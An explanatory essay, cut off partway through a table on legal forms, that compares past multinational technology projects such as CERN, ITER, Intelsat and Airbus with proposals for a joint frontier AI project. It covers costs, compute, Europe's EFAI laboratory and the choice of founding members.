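# International technology projects as precedents for a joint frontier AI effort

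## What a joint technology project is, and the main cases

A joint technology project is a programme that several states fund and govern together to build or run a technology. European governments started such projects in the 1950s and 1960s, when particle accelerators, rockets and uranium plants cost more than most of them could pay alone. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the best-known result. Other groups of states have built airliners, communications satellites, a space station and, in wartime, the atomic bomb.

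Several researchers and policy groups now propose that states build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in the same way. Some proposals go further and aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people are paid for, though definitions vary. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed developing frontier AI among eight functions that international bodies might take on. They judged only that it might serve three of their four goals for AI governance.

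If several states were to build frontier AI together, the lessons they could draw from earlier joint projects would depend on how closely an AI model resembles what those projects built.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers find good values for the weights through training. The network makes predictions about an enormous body of text, code and images, and a program measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later ones. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems and for giving answers that people prefer.

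Training an AI model takes compute, or processing power, which developers measure in total operations or in hours of use on GPUs, the chips they train on. It also takes data, and researchers who can keep a training run on tens of thousands of chips from failing. Money buys most of this. States can pool money and data centres fairly easily. Researchers are harder to pool because private companies employ most of the people who have trained a frontier model, so a group of states that starts without such a company is at a disadvantage.

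AI differs most from the older projects in its finished product. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026) that crews there spent 24 hours in November 2026 lowering a five-storey, 1,400-tonne module between two others, with five centimetres to spare on each side. A module that size is too large to steal. Model weights, by contrast, are computer files that anyone with access can copy to ordinary storage. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and the owner may never notice. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, which takes far less compute than training it.

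Even nuclear technology, the comparison that writers on AI governance make most readily, offers no close equivalent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of these works, Sastry and colleagues compare control of AI chips with control of uranium, but concede that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

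Hosting or leaving a project means something different when its product can be copied. The host state is the member whose territory contains the main facility. At a laboratory, the host has the machine, and a member that leaves loses the use of it. Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, according to CERN's *Our Member States*, and the accelerators stayed near Geneva throughout. A member that left an AI project with a copy of the weights would still have the product.

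A copied model still needs a data centre before it can serve many users, though, and newer models overtake it. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate held, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million to match four years later, even without theft. An exclusive AI model could therefore lose most of its value in the time a physics laboratory takes for one upgrade. CERN, for example, allows up to four years for the current round of work on its accelerators, according to *The road to HiLumi*.

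### Four kinds of joint project

Joint projects differ most in what the members get for their money, and four kinds are worth keeping apart.

In a *shared research facility*, the members pay for an instrument that none of them would build alone, and their scientists take turns using it and publish their results. CERN works this way, and so will ITER. Members often make in-kind contributions of components, services or computing time instead of paying cash. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Union's fusion agency and three industrial firms finished the last of the vacuum vessel sections that Europe owed ITER. A research project can also work without a central site. The Human Genome Project divided the human DNA sequence among laboratories in several countries, which put their results online for anyone to use.

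A *shared utility* sells a service, and its owners are usually its main customers. Intelsat carried telephone calls and television by satellite. Urenco and Eurodif enriched uranium for power stations. Because the owners receive the revenue, they care about prices and shares, and they may prefer weighted voting, in which a member's voting power depends on its investment or use. A utility can also keep its technology from its customers. For example, a power company that buys enriched uranium does not learn how to build a centrifuge. The AI counterpart would be a model that members query over a network while the weights stay in one guarded place.

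An *industrial consortium* is a group of firms from the member states that designs and makes a product, either for sale or for the members' own armed forces. Airbus is the commercial example, and the F-35 fighter is the largest military one. Governments watch which countries get the jobs and the know-how. Many insist on fair return, the rule that a member's firms receive contracts in proportion to what the member pays. Some consortia have a lead partner, a member that provides so much of the money or technology that the project depends on it. The United States is the lead partner in the F-35.

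The *secret weapons programme* is the rarest kind. A few allies pool scientists and materials because they fear that an enemy will build the weapon first, and they share secrets that they keep from everyone else, often including their own parliaments. The British-American atomic project of the Second World War is the only example among the cases here. Its members cared less about cost than about who was allowed to know what, and what each would be free to do after the war.

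The kinds of joint project overlap. The European Space Agency (ESA), for example, flies scientific missions like a research body and awards contracts like a consortium. A joint AI project would be even harder to classify, because the same model weights can be a research instrument, a paid service, a commercial product and a military asset at once. Rules copied from only one kind of project would leave out some of what members want from the model.

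### The cases

The table groups the cases roughly by kind and gives their state in late 2026.

| Project | Dates | Members | Purpose | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1954– | 12 founding states, now 25, nearly all European | Particle physics | Active; main accelerator shut for an upgrade |
| ITER | Agreement signed 2006 | EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, US | Experimental fusion reactor | Under construction; seven of nine core modules in place |
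| European XFEL and FAIR | Agreements signed 2009 and 2010 | Germany as host, Russia and other states | X-ray laser near Hamburg; ion accelerator at Darmstadt | XFEL running; FAIR under construction |
| International Space Station | Main agreement signed 1998 | US, Russia, Japan, Canada, European states | Laboratory in orbit | In orbit, nearing retirement |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | US, UK, Japan, France, Germany, China | Sequence of human DNA | Complete; data public |
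| ELDO and ESA | 1964–1975; 1975– | ELDO: six European states and Australia; ESA: now 23 states | ELDO: a satellite launcher; ESA: launchers, satellites and science | ELDO gone, its work taken over by ESA; ESA active |
| Intelsat | 1964– | US and eventually more than 100 other states | Communications satellites | Private since 2001; part of the operator SES since 2025 |
| Urenco | Treaty signed 1970 | UK, Netherlands, West Germany | Uranium enrichment by centrifuge | Active |
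| Eurodif | 1973– | France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Iran | Uranium enrichment by gas diffusion | Plant closed in 2012 |
| Airbus | 1970– | French and German firms, later Spanish and British ones, with state backing | Airliners | A single company with shares on the stock market |
| F-35 | Development contract 2001 | US and eight partners, seven since Turkey's removal | Fighter aircraft | In production and in service |
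| FCAS | 2017– | France, Germany, Spain | Fighter with drones and a data network | Fighter abandoned in June 2026; network continues |
| British-American atomic project | 1943–1946 | US, UK, with Canada | Atomic bomb | Ended when US law cut off the exchange of information |

Three of the rows changed during 2026. CERN switched off the Large Hadron Collider, its largest accelerator, after a final run, and teams will replace 1.2 kilometres of the machine, according to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider is embarking on its most ambitious upgrade yet*. ITER expects to install its last two core modules by the second quarter of 2027, and the assembly is six months ahead of plan, as 观察者网 also reported. However, that plan dates from 2024 and replaced earlier, much more optimistic ones.

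Germany and France dropped the joint fighter jet at the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), one of the most expensive projects in the table at €100 billion. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reported that the German chancellor and the French president saw no way out of months of deadlock over control and specifications. A German official said that a network linking aircraft and drones would continue as a European system (AFP, *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*). By the autumn, Airbus, which had represented Germany and Spain in the project, was pressing for an early decision on a new fighter partnership (Aviation Week, *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan*).

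### How to argue from a precedent

People who want a joint AI project often call it a "CERN for AI". In a 2023 project for an AI governance course, Darryl Wright complained that some of these proposals were vague and left it unclear whether the goal was to make AI safer or more capable. Wright also warned that the comparison can create a false sense that we already know how to build such an organisation. The label covers quite different things. Ho and colleagues named CERN and ITER as precedents for an "AI Safety Project", which would give researchers compute and access to advanced models to work on reducing risks. For a body that would develop frontier AI or spread access to it, they instead cited the vaccine partnership Gavi and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank.

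Wright proposed asking what mechanism makes CERN work and whether the same mechanism would work for AI. CERN's founding convention limits it to "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character", and that limit is a large part of why it works. Members don't expect to profit from selling the results or to be put at a military disadvantage by sharing them, so they can publish everything and let almost any friendly state join.

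The same test works on any case by comparing the features that matter for the rule one hopes to borrow: who leads the field, who profits, how secret the work is and how fast the technology moves. CERN differs greatly from frontier AI on all four, because in frontier AI private companies lead, the product earns money, developers guard the weights of their best models, and a model can fall behind within months. The atomic project comes closer on secrecy and speed, but governments ran it and nobody sold its product to the public. Intelsat had paying customers and one country far ahead of the rest, but no member could have copied its satellites and taken them home, as it could with model weights.

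None of this rules a case out altogether, because each lesson depends on only some of the case's features. CERN's method of splitting costs among richer and poorer states depends on members sharing a large bill over many years, as they would in an AI project. CERN's openness depends on its results being harmless to give away, which may not be true of an AI project's results. A founder could sensibly copy CERN's cost-sharing without its openness.

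Critics of the nuclear comparison also object more broadly that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is software that is hard to detect and has uses across the whole economy. Hatz accepts these differences but answers that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence. It can make bold proposals easier to discuss, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered placing atomic energy under international control. It can also provide a warning, which requires only that the cause of a past failure is present again. Ord, whose study is among those that Hatz reviews, draws such a warning from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb programme. Since security at Los Alamos could not keep the key ideas secret, Ord argues, an AI project should not plan on a long lead over its rivals.

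Hatz is right about warnings, I would say of no treaty clause.

The defence holds for warnings, but copying a treaty clause still requires close similarity, because the clause worked under particular conditions and may fail without them.

The evidence has weaknesses. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work is also in Hatz's review, point out that the early attempt to control atomic energy is a single case and that the historical record may be biased. The thirteen cases in the table are better evidence than one, but they are still few and differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of a single voting rule or withdrawal clause.

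Studying only the projects that survived also distorts the picture. Suppose that ten projects require unanimous votes and eight of them collapse. A historian who writes only about the other two will find unanimity in both, and may recommend it. To judge the rule, the historian would need to know how many projects failed with it and how many failed without it. But failed projects leave fewer archives and official histories, and those that never got past the first negotiation leave almost nothing. That is a reason to give ELDO, Eurodif and FCAS as much attention as CERN and Airbus, and to check which parts of a project have survived. According to a European source whom Rinke quotes, officials looked for a way to keep the name FCAS for the remaining systems, so that the French president could give up the fighter without declaring the whole project dead.

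## Deciding what a joint AI project is for

The founders of a joint project have to decide its purpose early, because most of the other terms follow from it. A laboratory that publishes its findings can admit almost any friendly state. A project that gives its members a model has to stay close to the frontier, or they will buy a better one elsewhere. If the purpose is to keep everyone else from building AGI, the project needs the United States as a member and some leverage over China.

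Researchers have proposed joint AI projects for each of these purposes, with very different costs. A research laboratory might start with about a billion euros, while a single training run in a project to monopolise AGI might cost a trillion dollars. Seven European governments launched such a research laboratory in December 2026.

### A public research laboratory

Firms that build frontier AI compete to release products every few months, so they have little reason to pay for research that may fail or take many years. Supporters of a public laboratory want governments to pay for it instead. *Frontier AI initiative*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, makes this case for a non-profit laboratory that France, Germany and the European Commission were then planning. CFG wanted the laboratory to concentrate on reliable models, meaning models whose workings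 people can inspect, that keep working under unusual conditions and that leave human users in control. It argued that public administrations, armed forces and manufacturers need such models and would adopt them more readily than today's. Once a line of research could attract private capital, the laboratory would hand it over to new companies.

CFG uses CERN as its precedent but borrows less from it than the slogan "CERN for AI" suggests. It points to CERN's mixed teams, in which researchers of more than a hundred nationalities work together. An AI laboratory could use such teams without copying the rest of CERN. If a team belongs to no single country, managers can move money from a weak project to a strong one without taking it away from a member state.

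The comparison with CERN fails on secrecy. CFG wants the new laboratory to take on security-sensitive and dual-use work, which has both civilian and military applications, and warns that spies and thieves will want the results. CERN's convention rules out such work. CERN therefore never had to write the rules that a laboratory with secrets needs for vetting its staff and deciding which members see what.

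CERN also attracts physicists because it has an accelerator they cannot find anywhere else. An AI researcher who wants the largest computers will find them at a private firm, which probably pays better too. A joint AI laboratory would have to attract people with freedom and interesting problems. CFG recognises this and lists scientific freedom alongside competitive salaries.

Some European schemes that sound like CERN would provide only the equipment. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. The Commission justified them as necessary for the "open, collaborative development of the most complex AI models" (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). By July 2026 it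 was offering €10 billion to firms that would build seven of them, and hoped to draw in another €20 billion of private money (McNeil, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). A gigafactory has chips and electricity but, unlike CERN, does not come with a permanent scientific staff or a research programme that the member states have agreed on. CFG therefore treats the gigafactories as suppliers of compute to the laboratory.

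### A partnership to reach the frontier

A research laboratory can succeed without training one of the world's best models, but a second group of proposals makes training one the project's main purpose. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. Bridge powers are countries with substantial AI talent and compute that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research, is among the paper's 29 authors.

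Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without its own frontier model must choose between dependency and weakness. It can buy access from American or Chinese suppliers, who may later raise the price, withhold the best versions, copy sensitive data or cut the service off. Or it can limit its use of foreign AI and fall behind in productivity, science and defence. Pooling resources offers a way out because training a model costs the same however many countries use it. Ten countries that share a training run equally each pay a tenth of the cost, and all get the complete model. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

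Few countries could afford to build frontier AI alone. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In an October 2025 count of large computing clusters, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. Abecassis and colleagues also projected the cost of the world's most expensive training run and most expensive cluster.

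| Year | Leading training run | Leading compute cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues projected costs by simple extrapolation. For training runs, they started from the estimated cost of xAI's Grok 4, $480 million without salaries, and multiplied it by 2.4 each year, the average growth between 2016 and 2024. For clusters, they multiplied by 1.9. Other forecasters they cite disagree widely. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. Epoch AI, the research group behind much of the data, warns against relying on such figures. The CFG brief assumes that the cost of developing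 a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year. Over four years, costs would rise 33-fold at a rate of 2.4 and 150-fold at 3.5, so a finance ministry could not responsibly commit to a fixed share of an unknown total.

The plan also depends on European data centres that are running late. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five gigafactories by 2027. According to McNeil, the EU had raised the number to seven by July 2026 but was only then inviting firms to bid. Electricity can cost two or three times as much in Europe as in the United States or China, and Europe makes few of the components that data centres need. The chips would still come from American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note. A partnership could end its members' dependence on American models but leave them dependent on American hardware, and Washington could then slow the project by delaying export licences.

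The blueprint's figure on talent is less encouraging than it sounds. Of the hundred most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. That includes people such as a Canadian who has spent fifteen years at a Californian firm. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" such people with good salaries and a worthwhile mission, and some would probably come. But citations reflect published ideas, and keeping an enormous training run going takes different knowledge, which firms have recently tended not to publish.

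Abecassis and colleagues name CERN, Airbus, ITER, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project as precedents, but admit that nobody has yet built frontier AI this way. CERN is the precedent for having members contribute in proportion to their means. Airbus is the closest in purpose, since European governments backed it to catch up with an American industry that was well ahead. But airlines keep aircraft for decades, so a late entrant with one good design can earn money from it for a long time, whereas an AI model can lose its customers within months. Airbus also began with firms that already knew how to build aircraft. The bridge powers have few candidates for that role besides the French company Mistral, which runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres but, McNeil writes, has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek.

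A cheaper alternative is for a government to run openly released models on its own machines. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Abecassis and colleagues say in one place that these models trail the best closed ones by more than six months, and in another that the lag is three months for some abilities. With either lag, a country could save billions by waiting a few months for an open model.

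They give several reasons against waiting. Licences may forbid military use. Countries that lead in AI will earn profits that fund the next advance, while followers pay repeatedly to catch up. If AI begins to automate AI research, a gap of a few months could become very large. The most persuasive reason is that once open models become dangerous enough, the governments of the countries that produce them may forbid their release on security grounds. A country that had relied on downloading them would keep the models it had but get no newer ones. If such a ban is likely, the partnership is a form of insurance, and its members need a team that can train a good model far more than they need the best model in the world.

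Abecassis and colleagues write that the partnership need not match American spending, that it could bet on new methods and on reliability, and that it would leave behind trained people and better data even if it failed to reach the frontier. That makes the proposal easier to defend, but it also makes failure hard to recognise. If the partnership trails the frontier by a year, members who expected frontier models will see a failure, while members who wanted a reserve capacity might see a success. Founders should therefore write down which of the two they want, and how far behind the frontier the project may fall before they stop paying for it.

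### A monopoly on AGI

Neither a research laboratory nor a bridge-power partnership would stop others from building more powerful systems. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project that would, in which the United States and a group of allies build AGI together and agree that nobody else may. He defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, at every level of skill, at better value than human experts can.

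The monopoly is meant to give the project time to check its systems. MacAskill expects that AI may at some point speed up its own development so much that years of progress happen in months. A developer with competitors close behind would then risk being overtaken if it stopped to run checks. One with a secure lead could pause for a few months, hold back dangerous uses and let beneficial ones go first. It would also have fewer copies of the weights to guard. His second aim is to keep any single country from controlling the result, since a government with sole control of such a system might become a world dictatorship. He thinks most of the benefit of an international project comes from achieving both aims together.

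The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States held the largest share when it began in 1964. Member governments would buy shares, vote according to their holdings and receive a return, with the United States holding just over half the shares. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would attempt alone. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations (a one followed by 27 zeros) outside it. Non-member countries that kept to the same limit would get cheap access to models and a portion of the profits, while those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

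MacAskill compares the allied project with three alternatives. A project run by the United States alone would decide faster and might keep secrets better, but it would put one government in charge. A global project under the United Nations would be more legitimate but, he thinks, much less feasible. Private development under regulation would spread power more widely and probably produce more innovation, but companies would race each other. He prefers the allied project only tentatively. His main worries are that it could be bureaucratic, make bad decisions and concentrate power, even though part of its purpose is to keep power from being concentrated.

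MacAskill lists ways that allies could persuade the United States to share a project it might build alone. They could help to pay for it, supply researchers and secure the chip supply. They could also threaten to block exports of the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced chips, or to start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". Even if members of the bridge-power partnership never expected to finish that programme, they could trade it for a place in the American project. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look implausible today, but they would become credible if leaders believed that AGI was close and that whoever lacked it would lose all influence. He thinks an American government with that belief would be more likely to agree to the project, but that American leaders are more likely to see AI as something on the scale of electricity. He therefore suggests keeping the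 plan ready in case opinion changes suddenly.

Intelsat resembles this plan in its ownership, but less was at stake. An Intelsat member that lost a vote might pay more for telephone circuits, whereas a country that lost a vote about AGI might lose its independence, which is why MacAskill proposes several technical safeguards against an American seizure. Intelsat also did not have to stop anyone from doing what they could already do, because hardly any country could launch a communications satellite in 1964. Companies in both the United States and China already train frontier models. The monopoly would require the American companies to give up their independent work, and it would require China either to join, as MacAskill hopes, or to accept a limit that its main rival controls.

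The limit may already be too loose. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some of these advanced the frontier. A ban starting at 10²⁷ would not have covered any of them. MacAskill would let the project lower the threshold as methods improve, but that would cover more developers, and inspectors would have to watch many more data centres.

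The projected costs also differ greatly. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, if recent trends in compute continue. At the growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues use, the figure for 2030 would be about $38 billion. Part of the gap comes from their different views of what AI will become. States that join for the smaller project might later be asked to fund the larger one.

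### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which European leaders launched at a technology summit in Paris on 2 December 2026, pursues the first of these purposes. *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency's press release, lists the founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. They want an open, non-profit research laboratory to work on problems that take too long for venture capital and too much computing power for universities. They also want the laboratory to keep AI researchers in Europe and lead to new companies.

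It appears to be the same project CFG described, under a slightly different name. CFG expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026. That February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the planners had chosen early research topics but had not decided who would fund the laboratory, where it would be or who would lead it. The launch came about eight months after the end of the quarter CFG had named, and the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That would be more than a year after the original target, a long delay in a field where models become outdated within months.

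The founders promise more than €1 billion for the first phase. Private partners, including AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. The participating states plan to give the laboratory 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, also for five years. They have not committed to this, and the legal body that would bind them does not exist yet. They intend to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form for digital projects that several member states run together, and the Commission has promised to speed up its approval.

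EFAI's funding is unusual for a public laboratory because private firms have made the largest definite cash promise, while governments mainly contribute computing time and legal standing. Companies that sell chips or data-centre services have good reasons to support a large user of both, but those reasons may change, and five years is short for research that venture capitalists consider too slow. CERN's member states, by contrast, pay for the laboratory themselves every year.

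EFAI's research is supposed to go "beyond large language models", the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The early topics Bertuzzi listed were reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards; agents, which carry out tasks on their own; AI that controls machines; and world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. The leading firms work on all of these too, but a newcomer has a better chance where the methods are unsettled than where it would have to repeat others' work with less money.

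EFAI's supporters also describe it as a way to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, but long-term research will not give a ministry a European model to use in 2028. Open science makes reducing that reliance harder, because everyone can read a published discovery and the firms with the most compute can often exploit it first. If EFAI published a way to train agents with a tenth of the usual data, American and Chinese developers might have products built on the method before any European start-up did. Keeping the method secret would break the promise of openness and turn EFAI into the security-conscious laboratory that CFG had in mind. The founders would do well to agree on a rule for publication before EFAI makes a valuable discovery.

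Other European programmes pursue the catch-up goal more directly. In February 2026 the European Commission opened a competition to fund a single project that would train a frontier model, according to its *Turning strategy into action* (2026). In May Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, began a €125 million programme to create frontier AI laboratories in Europe. Jano Costard, who leads such competitions there, said that the global race was moving too fast to wait for other players, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). These schemes allow EFAI to leave language models to others and take longer-term risks. However, the schemes will probably compete for the same researchers, and perhaps for time on the same public computers. Germany is a founder of EFAI, but its SPRIND programme means it does not rely on the joint project alone.

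EFAI also has a scientific advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

### How far 100 million GPU hours go

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU hours would keep about 11,400 GPUs busy all year. The number of operations they perform depends on the type of chip. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At 40% of its maximum, which is typical for a well-run job, each H100 performs about 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, or 1.4×10¹⁸ an hour. Over 100 million GPU hours, that comes to about 1.4×10²⁶ operations a year.

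The amount of computation depends heavily on which chip is assumed. The same number of hours on Nvidia's older A100s, which some public supercomputers still use, would yield less than a third as much, while its newer B200s would yield more than twice as much. A founding agreement that sets contributions in "GPU hours" without naming a chip therefore lets members meet their commitments with their oldest machines. Setting contributions as a number of operations would be safer.

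The table compares EFAI's planned allocation with machines that European governments own or want to build. It assumes every chip runs all year, which none does in practice.

| Source of compute | Chips | GPU hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's planned allocation | about 11,400 | 100 million |
| Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany | 24,000 | 210 million |
| One EU gigafactory, as planned | at least 100,000 | at least 876 million |
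| All seven gigafactories | at least 700,000 | at least 6.1 billion |

EFAI would thus receive the equivalent of about half of one existing supercomputer, or about a ninth of one future gigafactory. Its 11,400 chips would equal about 1% of the 1,079,000 H100 equivalents that Abecassis and colleagues counted in the United States in 2025.

Even so, EFAI's allocation for one year would more than cover Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations for a single model, which would take about 70 million H100 hours under the same assumptions. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million. Abecassis and colleagues projected $1.1 billion for the leading training run of 2026. The two cost figures measure different things, because the projection is for the most expensive run in the industry, while Kaplan described most of one company's models. Still, they suggest that a strong model may cost considerably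 less to train than the blueprint implies, provided that the developer already knows how to train one.

That proviso covers most of the expense. Before a firm starts its final training run, it tests many designs and data mixtures on smaller models, and most of these attempts fail. It also uses compute to write and filter training examples, test the finished model and serve customers. Abecassis and colleagues likewise separate the price of one model from the price of a programme that keeps up. If EFAI spent a quarter of its hours on one final run, that run would get about 3.5×10²⁵ operations. A newcomer would also get less out of each operation than Anthropic does, because it would lack the methods that Anthropic has developed over years and keeps private.

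Time is also a limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations on all 11,400 chips would take about eight and a half months, during which nobody else at the laboratory could use a GPU. Training also works best on chips in one place with very fast links between them, but seven governments may each offer part of a machine in their own country. Researchers can split training across distant sites, and Abecassis and colleagues propose to do some of it, but they expect concentrated compute to keep an advantage. For EFAI, 100 million hours of computing time would be much less useful spread across seven sites than at a single site.

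EFAI's planned public compute adds up to about 7×10²⁶ operations on H100s over five years. Even if all of it went to training a single model, the total would be below the 10²⁷ operations at which MacAskill's treaty would start to require permission. The allocation also stays flat while leading training runs become more expensive. If their cost grows 2.4-fold each year, it will be about 33 times as high in the fifth year as in the first.

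On this budget, EFAI could not keep pace with the largest firms by scaling up, and its founders have not said they want it to. It could test new ideas on models of moderate size, and once or twice it could train a respectable model. The budget is sensible for a research laboratory, but a government that expects EFAI to replace American suppliers should plan for one many times larger.

### Would another kind of institution do more?

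Some critics agree that states should cooperate on AI but oppose a joint laboratory as the way to do it. One objection is that a laboratory that starts behind would add little to safety, because the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe will come from the leaders, and a trailing laboratory would not slow them down. It may even add another competitor to the race. On this view, governments should first create an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new body's inspectors could examine the most advanced models wherever they are.

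MacAskill's reasoning gives this objection some support. He expects most of the safety benefit of an international project to come from its monopoly and from the limits it places on the leading country. A European laboratory with 1% of America's compute would provide neither.

Supporters of a laboratory can answer that seven European governments could launch EFAI on their own, but would need American and Chinese consent to inspect the leading developers in those countries. Inspectors who have trained large models themselves would also be better at judging whether a company's safety tests mean anything. Abecassis and colleagues add that states with a capable model of their own would have more weight in negotiations over common rules. This last argument is the weakest for a project of EFAI's size, because a laboratory that no one sees as a threat gives its owners little bargaining power.

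An inspectorate and a laboratory compete for scarce experts and for ministers' attention. Whether inspection should come first depends on the founders' purpose. If they want safety above all, they should use their political influence to gain access to the leading companies, and a laboratory is useful mainly for training inspectors and developing tests. If they want independence from foreign suppliers, an inspectorate will not provide it. Under MacAskill's treaty, the body that builds AGI would also approve and oversee large training runs elsewhere. That would require fewer experts, but it would make the project the regulator of its own competitors, and outsiders would have good reason to suspect it of refusing permission to protect its commercial interests.

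The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a different objection in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He argues for leaving AGI to private companies and opening their shares to investors worldwide. Such companies already have the researchers and the computers. Governments would not have to build a laboratory or decide how to divide votes, and people in many countries would have a stake in the profits. For a small country, buying shares in a leading developer would be faster than founding a rival.

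However, shares do not give governments everything they want. A pension fund in Seoul that owned 2% of an American AI company would receive dividends, but it would have no copy of the weights and could not stop the American government from restricting exports of the company's best model. MacAskill's plan is partly similar to Bostrom's, because companies and individuals could buy shares in the joint project and earn a return. But he gives votes only to governments, to make the project more legitimate and easier for them to accept.

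Bostrom's objection is therefore strongest against projects whose members mostly fear missing out on the profits, since they could get a share of those by buying stock, without a treaty. It is much weaker for governments that fear a foreign supplier will cut them off, or that want a say in what the most powerful systems are allowed to do.

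## Choosing the first members and the legal form

Governments that still want a joint project have to decide who will sign first and what kind of organisation to create. Both choices affect how soon work can begin. A few ministries can sign a memorandum within weeks, while a treaty usually needs approval from every member's parliament. But a memorandum does not create a legal body that can own a data centre. EFAI has its first members but no legal body yet.

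### Starting small or starting broad

A small founding group agrees faster because fewer governments can hold out for a concession, and its members can share secrets more easily if they already trust one another. But it has less money, and it leaves out countries that may build a rival project or ignore the project's rules.

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, attributes part of CERN's success to its small group of founders, who were European neighbours with similar aims. After deciding to build the laboratory, they soon agreed on a convention that kept it out of military and commercial work. Frazier doubts that an AI body could start the same way, because it would have to study risks to the whole world and would need data, computing power and experts from companies and from many more countries. This is a good argument about a global research body,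 but it matters less for a project that supplies a model to its own members, which needs only enough members to pay for the chips.

MacAskill would start his AGI project with nine countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are home to essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries could join later. MacAskill admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible one. He leaves out Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, so that China will be more likely to join. The project would then depend on a supplier that lacks a founder's rights, and China might still not join.

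Belfield (2024) suggests an even smaller first step in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its allies and private companies would agree on a pilot project and increase their investment as they learn from it. They would then bring in the remaining frontier projects, and negotiate with adversaries last. A failed pilot would cost little, but adversaries could meanwhile build their own systems.

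### Four legal forms

A project needs legal personality before it can buy chips or hold the rights to a model. Legal personality is the capacity to own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Without it, one or more members must own everything for the group.

| Legal form | What it can own | Time to set up | How firmly it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Property in its own name, often with immunity from the host's courts | Often about a year after signature, for ratification | Firmly, under international law | CERN, ITER |
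| Company owned by states | Whatever the host's law allows | Weeks or months, once the owners agree | As firmly as the owners' contract, or more if a treaty backs it | European XFEL, Urenco |
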